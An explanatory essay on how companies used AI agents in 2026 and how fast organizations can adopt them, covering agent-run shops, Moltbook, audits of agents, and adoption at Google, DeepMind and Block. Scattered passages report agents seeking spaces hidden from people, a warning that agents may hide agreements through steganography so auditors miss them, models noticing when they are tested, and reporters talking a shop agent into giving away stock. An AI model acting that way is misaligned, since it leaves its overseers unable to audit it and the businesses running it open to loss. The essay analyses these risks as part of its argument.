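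Fixed procedures helped Claudius more than a boss did. Its offers became more realistic once it had to research prices and delivery times before making them. Adding a third agent to design T-shirts and other merchandise also helped, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate. But these changes didn't make the shop hard to cheat. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a vending machine run by Claudius, the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

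Andon Labs has since opened a shop and a café. In each, a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read resumes, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers by itself. At the shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

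In August, Luna, an AI store manager, fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and first had to be reminded of it. A month later, according to Slashdot, a visitor from the news site SFGate found the shop empty of customers and losing money fast.

Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, resembles Suleyman's "modern Turing test". Models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. At an early count, 15 businesses had together made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and none was profitable. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results don't rule out later success, but they are far from the $1 million that Suleyman expected an AI to make in 2026.

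### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where agents post and comment, brought together a much larger group of agents without giving them a common job. It opened on January 28, 2026, and claimed more than 1.5 million agents five days later, according to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that appeared to invent religions and write manifestos against humanity. One agent called for private spaces where people couldn't read what agents said to each other.

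People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook. According to Fortune (2026), the security company Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people controlled the agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site couldn't distinguish an agent from "just a human with a script". *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some people also seem to have posed as agents. Nobody has established how many of the most alarming posts were written or prompted by people.

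Suleyman called the posts "a performance, a mirage" and a reminder of how well AI mimics human language, according to Telecom Live's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has one word*. Kantrowitz (2026), in *MoltBook Is A Warning*, agreed that most of the posts were role-playing but worried about what would happen when the agents weren't role-playing, because they could also control their own computers.

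Moltbook is weak evidence about how agents would behave in an insurance company, where they would have assigned tasks and results to deliver. Moltbook's security risk is more relevant. Nolan reports that researchers warned the site had the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted text, private data and a way to send messages out. A company's internal message board could have all three if agents that read outside mail can post on it.

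The number of agents was also misleading. If one manager starts 88 agents with the same instructions and they all recommend a price cut, the recommendations repeat the manager's opinion and are not 88 independent judgments.

### Roles, incentives and audits

Companies already get acceptable work from people who are careless, biased or selfish by giving them roles, rewarding good results and auditing what they do. They could manage agents the same way, and some of this should be easier because a company can copy an agent, reset it and read its messages.

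Assigning roles to agents works, as the merchandise agent showed, but agents need more detailed instructions than employees do. An employee who calculates loan profits usually knows that discrimination is illegal even if her job description doesn't mention it. Shen and colleagues' agents ran on a model trained on similar principles, but they often failed to apply them to a narrow task. A company could have software add the same legal and ethical limits to every assignment, however small. It would also have to assign someone to check the combined result, as a finance director does when three departments make offers to one customer.

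Incentives carry over less well to agents. Agents have no careers to protect, so pay and promotion don't motivate them. If a company shuts one down and starts another copy, the new copy behaves the same way. Ten years with a clean record is a reason to trust an employee, but an agent's record is weaker evidence once the company switches to a new model.

An agent can't spend stolen money, and a company can change its goals by rewriting its instructions. When Shen and colleagues told some agents to ignore ethics, groups with a larger share of normally instructed agents behaved more ethically but did worse at business. The groups with the best combinations of ethics and business scores often had the same kind of instructions for every agent. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking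 prices of the sellers whose agents got that instruction.

Companies can also design rules under which agents with different goals produce a fair result. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as one way to do this. The payroll and pricing agents could bid for the programmer's time from fixed budgets, so neither could get more of it by marking everything as urgent. Somebody would still have to set the budgets, and that decision would settle much of the dispute in advance.

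Training agents on their group's results might work better than giving them written instructions, but it is hard to tell how much each agent contributed. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, lists this among the problems that may need new methods. Virani also warns that optimizing how agents communicate can lead them to hide messages in ordinary text, a practice called steganography. An auditor could then read every email between the purchasing and inspection agents and still miss an agreement hidden in them.

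Audits benefit most from the differences between agents and people. A company can give an agent the same tempting invoice 1,000 times and erase its memory after each attempt, which it can't do with an employee. If the agent does something forbidden once in 200 cases, 1,000 trials have a better than 99 percent chance of revealing it. The company can then change one sentence in the instructions and run the trials again. The results are less reliable if the agent recognizes that it is being tested, as models sometimes do.

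Audits by other agents are weaker. Adding reviewers alone didn't close the ethics gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments, and reviewers on the software team often ran the existing tests and approved the work. A reviewer needs a separate checklist and the power to stop the work, and it should preferably use a different model. People should write the checklist and examine a random sample of cases, including ones that every agent approved.

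A company could use the same method to rehearse a rare decision such as the manufacturer's 25 percent price cut. It could run copies of its sales, marketing and finance agents through the decision hundreds of times, with different costs and competitors, and look for cases where the agents ignore an objection or agree too quickly. It would still have to guess how its salespeople and customers would react, because it can't copy or reset them.

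## How companies used agents in 2026 and how fast they can change

Companies adopt agents more slowly than labs improve them, partly because employees and customers also have to adjust. In 2026 AI wrote most of the new code at several large technology companies, but there was little public evidence of agents carrying routine work between departments. Companies will have to change a lot about how they work before that becomes normal.

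### What companies ran in 2026

When a company says it uses agents, it may mean a pilot, in which a few employees try an agent on selected cases and could switch it off without customers noticing. It may also mean that one department relies on an agent for daily work, such as programming, and has its own staff check the results. Even the weaker reading of Suleyman's forecast requires more than either, because agents would have to move work between departments while people handle only the exceptions.

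Official statistics don't separate these uses, and no statistical office seems to count the companies whose agents work across departments. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, 20 percent of EU companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, as did 55 percent of those with 250 or more. These figures include companies that use only a single speech-recognition program.

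The best academic evidence is about a year old. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams in depth. Only 86 of the 306 (28 percent) worked on agents already in use, which shows how easily a survey can mix working systems with plans and prototypes. The sample wasn't random, so that percentage can't be applied to all agent projects.

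According to the survey summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68 percent of the agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. For 74 percent, developers relied mainly on people to judge the results, and 70 percent used an off-the-shelf model with written instructions instead of one trained for the job. Because mistakes add up from step to step, it is sensible for a person to check the work after ten. But a price change that takes 100 steps would then need a person at least nine times, far too often to pass the test for the weaker reading of the forecast.

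The limit of ten steps partly reflects what companies allowed. Developers named reliability as their biggest problem and deliberately restricted what their agents could do. Pan and colleagues found that developers made agents reliable more through the design of the surrounding system than through better algorithms. Some of these agents could probably have taken more steps, and a company that trusted the results might raise the limit from ten steps to 50 in an afternoon.

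Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with the models of late 2026. The closest follow-up is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, an interview study published in June 2026. It covers how software developers step in while an agent is running, what they inspect afterward and which tasks they no longer do themselves. Interviews can explain how people supervise agents, but they can't show whether the 68 percent figure has fallen to, say, 40 percent.

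Within single departments, companies have taken agents furthest in programming. AI wrote 25 percent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 percent by the fall of 2025 and 75 percent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review the code. Google also says that agents and developers together completed a complicated migration of old code six times faster than a year earlier.

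Other companies report similar shares. According to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, AI generates at least 65 percent of new code at Snap, which makes Snapchat, and Meta wanted 65 percent of the engineers in some teams to use AI for more than three-quarters of their code in the first half of 2026. Meta's number is a target, which gives engineers a reason to use AI even where it doesn't help.

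Outside programming, the better studies are about AI that assists a person. *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026), a report by Frontier, an analyst firm that advises heads of IT, cites two. In one, 5,172 customer-support workers resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with AI assistance, and the less experienced workers gained the most. The other was a randomized experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 organizations. Those who actively used an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no wider change in who did which tasks.

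That second result is unsurprising when the tool is given to individuals. A worker can answer her own email faster, but she can't cancel a meeting that six colleagues still attend. An agent that acts for a whole department might have a larger effect, but only if the department changes what it does.

### Google DeepMind: more code, the same pace

Google DeepMind is unusually well placed to use agents because it builds the models itself, its employees understand them, and much of its work is software. By September 2026, AI made 91.3 percent of the lab's code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Yet *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model, concluded in October that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". End-to-end here means the whole path from a research idea to a finished model.

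Only 11.9 percent of merge requests (proposals to add finished changes to the shared code) counted as fully autonomous. According to Huxiu, a request counted if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, corrected the agent repeatedly or rewrote central parts themselves.

The 88.1 percent figure isn't the share of the work that people did. It groups an engineer who typed three sentences in an afternoon while an agent wrote 2,000 lines with one who rewrote half the code. But it matters for coordination because in both cases the change had to wait whenever the engineer was at lunch or in a meeting.

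Amdahl's law explains much of the rest. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes that ten times as fast, the work takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so the lab develops models only about 1.4 times as fast. The other 70 percent would include choosing experiments, interpreting their results and waiting for training runs. Huxiu points out that training runs take months, and new chips and data centers take years.

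In October, Google credited Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment rather than to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its own successors, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

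The two statements can both be true if AI contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed. They also had different audiences. A lab chief in an interview wants progress to sound impressive, while a safety report that found a dramatic speed-up would invite demands for stricter precautions. The October report deserves more weight because it at least gives measurements.

By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on months of examining the company, concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

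Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

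Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI's study of the same question, *Research acceleration* (2026), separates how much its researchers use agents from how many experiments they run and how good the resulting models are. This separation is useful because such measures can differ widely, as they do in DeepMind's numbers.

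If METR is right, a company can reorganize around agents within about a year and benefit greatly. But that company was Anthropic, where AI researchers were using their own product. An insurer has regulators, outside customers and employees who didn't choose to work on AI, so Anthropic's pace is probably the fastest any large company could hope for.

### Block: cutting the managers first

In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, before anyone had shown that AI could do the work of the people it cut. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the main reason. The next month he and Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia published an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, proposing that AI take over the job of passing information from managers.

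They argue that companies have layers of management mainly because one person can keep only a few others informed. Block's employees mostly work remotely, so their plans, decisions and code already exist as digital records. An AI system would use these to maintain an up-to-date picture of what everyone is doing, which employees would consult instead of asking a manager. People would still make the decisions. Some would be specialists, some would be responsible for one problem at a time, and others would train colleagues while doing their own work.

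This is the clearest attempt by a large company to do part of what Suleyman predicted. If it works, a salesperson's question will no longer have to pass through three people to reach a programmer. But the plan is to spread information, and information alone wouldn't have settled the manufacturer's dispute over a 25 percent price cut.

Outsiders can't easily judge what has happened at Block since then. The company doesn't appear to have published how long decisions took, or how often two teams unknowingly did the same work, before and after the change. Its profits aren't a reliable measure either, because cutting thousands of salaries raises them for a while whether or not the remaining employees are well informed.

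The size of the cut is weak evidence too. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and almost 13,000 at the end of 2023. After the cut it still had considerably more employees than in 2019, when it operated without AI agents. Dorsey may have been correcting several years of fast hiring, with AI as an additional reason or a convenient one.

By removing its coordinators first, Block also took a risk that DeepMind didn't. If the AI system lacks their unwritten knowledge, Block can't simply switch back to the old process, because many of the people who ran it have left.

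### Why faster work gets stuck

Most companies will move more cautiously than Block. Suppose the pump manufacturer buys an agent in January 2027 to handle customers' requests for exceptions to the $430 price. The agent can read contracts on its first day, but the company will need much longer to get requests from sales through legal to IT without a person passing them along, for reasons that have little to do with the model.

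The existing process was designed for people. Sales may explain its requests at a meeting, but the form that then goes to legal has no space for the explanation. If the company replaces the clerk who forwards the form with an agent, legal gets the same incomplete form sooner. The company has to decide what legal needs to know and make sales write it down.

Companies also need to clean their data. A manufacturer with 8,000 products may have the wrong cost recorded for 2 percent of them, or 160 products. Experienced employees know which numbers to distrust, but an agent uses whatever is in the database. If nobody has a list of the errors, someone has to check all 8,000 products. At half an hour each, that takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Agents could do some of this checking, which is one of the better reasons to expect companies to change faster than they did with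 earlier software.

Roles are harder to change than records. The coordinator who now handles exceptions has to teach the agent what she knows, although she may lose her job as a result. Her manager can no longer do favors for customers, and the legal department gets the blame if an agent approves a bad contract. Each has a reason to ask for another review, and some of those reviews will be justified.

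Approvals may then take up most of the remaining time, as with the payment for the registered letters, and a better model can't shorten the wait for a supervisor. To shorten it, the company has to raise the limit below which nobody needs to sign. That requires confidence in the agent's error rate, which the company can get only by running the agent for a while.

Work done once a year takes even longer to hand over to agents. If a careful company starts in 2027, with agents watching one pricing season and working alongside people in the next, the agents won't take over until after the forecast's last deadline.

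Even a successful agent can produce disappointing results if the work it speeds up has to wait at the next stage. Suppose sales writes 40 special offers a week, legal can review 45, and IT can enter 60 in the order system. If an agent lets sales write 80, legal can still review only 45, so the company completes five more offers a week than before.

| Situation | Sales writes per week | Legal can review | IT can enter | Finished per week | Where the queue grows |
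|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 40 | 45 | 60 | 40 | Nowhere |
| Agent in sales | 80 | 45 | 60 | 45 | Legal, by 35 a week |
| Agents in sales and legal | 80 | 90 | 60 | 60 | IT, by 20 to 30 a week |

If only the sales department uses an agent, sales works twice as fast, but overall output rises by just an eighth. After ten weeks, 350 offers are waiting for legal review, so a new one waits almost eight weeks. By then, many customers will have bought a different pump.

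The company then gives legal an agent that also doubles its speed. Legal can now work through its backlog, but it sends IT more offers than IT can enter, so the queue moves to IT. Two of the three departments are twice as fast as before, but the company finishes only 50 percent more offers.

Delays grow even before a department reaches its limit, because requests don't arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time an offer spends at a stage is

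*T* = 1/(*c* − *a*),

where *a* is the number that arrive each week and *c* is the number the stage can handle. With 40 offers a week and a capacity of 45, an offer spends a fifth of a week at legal, or one working day. With 44 offers a week, it spends a full week there. A 10 percent increase in requests therefore makes the delay five times as long, and an agent that makes requests almost free can easily cause such an increase.

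Companies can limit how many offers sales may send, which keeps legal's queue short but gives up most of the agent's benefit. They can also let offers with small discounts skip legal review. If half of the 80 offers are routine, legal can handle the other 40 within its old capacity, and no department has to buy a second agent for reviews. But someone has to decide which offers count as routine, and sales will want that definition to be broad.

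### The scientists' backlog

A survey suggests that something like this queue already exists in science. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report answers from 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and almost half used it every day. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

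The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. A chemist can have an AI propose 50 compounds in a morning, but each one may take a week to test in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which is based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, predicts the same problem with agents. It also raises a concern about peer review, where other scientists check work before publication, because more papers would reach the same number of reviewers.

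The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of their time, and people are often wrong about how many hours a tool saves them. A longer list of hypotheses may also be useful, because a scientist who can choose the best five ideas from 50 may do better work than one who had only five, even though 45 remain untested.

A backlog does more harm in a company than in research, because customers are waiting for the offers they requested, while a hypothesis can go untested for a year without bothering anyone. But a company can remove its own approval steps, whereas a chemist can't skip the week in the laboratory.

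The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggests that AI could increase the need for coordination and decisions by multiplying some kinds of output, and that people who predict the automation of office work underestimate what other people's jobs involve. If marketing can produce 20 campaigns a month instead of two, somebody has to make sure they don't promise different prices for the same product. Agents could then take over a large amount of coordination without reducing the hours employees spend on it.

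This would make Suleyman's forecast hard to judge. Agents would be coordinating far more work than in 2026, so he could say he was right, but the manufacturer's managers would have no fewer meetings. Counting hours per finished offer as well as total hours would at least separate the two effects.

### Whether organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect models to keep improving quickly, so their argument doesn't depend on progress stalling. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which would affect work such as estimating lost orders.

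Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar argument in a July talk to AI researchers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone companies reach in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He draws on research into how earlier inventions spread, and distinguishes the discovery of a principle, such as electromagnetism, from the products people can use and from the changes they make to use them.

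Factory electrification shows why the last step can take so long. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how many factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and the largest gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

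A company that adds an agent to each step of its old approval process is doing much what those early factory owners did. But it can change a workflow in software over a weekend, without needing a new building, if the people involved agree. That makes 40 years a poor estimate for AI.

The economist Tyler Cowen agrees, and also uses the example of electricity. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, he said that adopting strong AI won't take 40 years but will take more than one or two (Cowen, 2026). He knows people at Anthropic who expect nearly everything to be rebuilt within one or two years, and he thinks they are very wrong because "the human bottlenecks are slow".

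The best objection to this view is that better agents could shorten the adjustment. An agent that can clean the product database, map an undocumented process and operate old programs through their ordinary screens removes much of what made earlier software projects slow. If METR's estimate for Anthropic held for the whole industry, the 27 months from November 2026 to February 2029 would bring as much progress as 54 months at the older pace. Companies would then have the models expected in spring 2031 on the older trend. That would help a great deal with data and reliability, but customers would still have 60 days' notice and the coordinator would still have a reason to delay.

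Narayanan considers his framework correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement makes the future very different from the past. The disagreement about DeepMind and Anthropic therefore matters to his argument, although even if a lab worked much faster, that alone wouldn't change who has to sign a contract.

Existing companies might also lose out to new ones that have nothing to redesign. A new insurer could give each customer a single number from the start, write its rules for agents to read, and never hire the people whose roles an old insurer has to renegotiate. Cowen expects "AI maniacs", his admiring term for people absorbed in using AI, to outcompete conventional professionals or their companies. He mentions a think tank that advertised for one person to do the work of an entire think tank using agents.

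The argument is strongest where a firm can start small and customers can switch easily, as in software or marketing. It applies less to insurance, where a new firm needs a license, capital to pay claims and customers who believe it will still exist in 20 years. Cowen himself imagines two-thirds of today's successful rule-following professionals losing their position over 20 to 25 years.

New firms would have to become large before they counted toward a forecast about large organizations. A company with 50 employees that doubles its headcount every year has 400 after three years. It may handle as much business as an older competitor with 4,000 employees, and it might need less coordination because it has fewer people and departments. Agents would then have removed the need for some of the coordination the older company does, which could be worth more to the new company's owners than having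 agents do that work.

The threat of competition from new firms could push established companies to change before those firms take much of their business. A board that sees a competitor answer customers in an hour has a reason to overrule a department that wants another review. But most boards will want to see a competitor's results first, and by late 2026 even Block had shown few.

### What outside forecasters expect

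Forecasters without a product to sell give much later dates than Suleyman, though for a different event. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions.

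The word "every" makes this milestone far broader than organizational coordination. A single occupation in which the best people stay ahead of AI, perhaps diplomacy or teaching small children, would be enough to delay it for decades. Agents could run an insurer's routine claims process without being good at either. Even the stronger reading of the forecast requires agents to do well only in the occupations within one institution.

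The panel answered in April and May 2026, before labs released that year's strongest models, so some members might choose earlier dates now. Their forecasts cover what AI can do and leave out the time companies need to adopt it. The forecasts are a reason to doubt the stronger reading, which is also about ability, because many members presumably expect judgment and persuasion to remain difficult for AI for a long time. They give little reason to doubt the weaker reading, because a forecaster could expect the institute's milestone in 2050 and still expect agents to pass routine work between departments by 2029.
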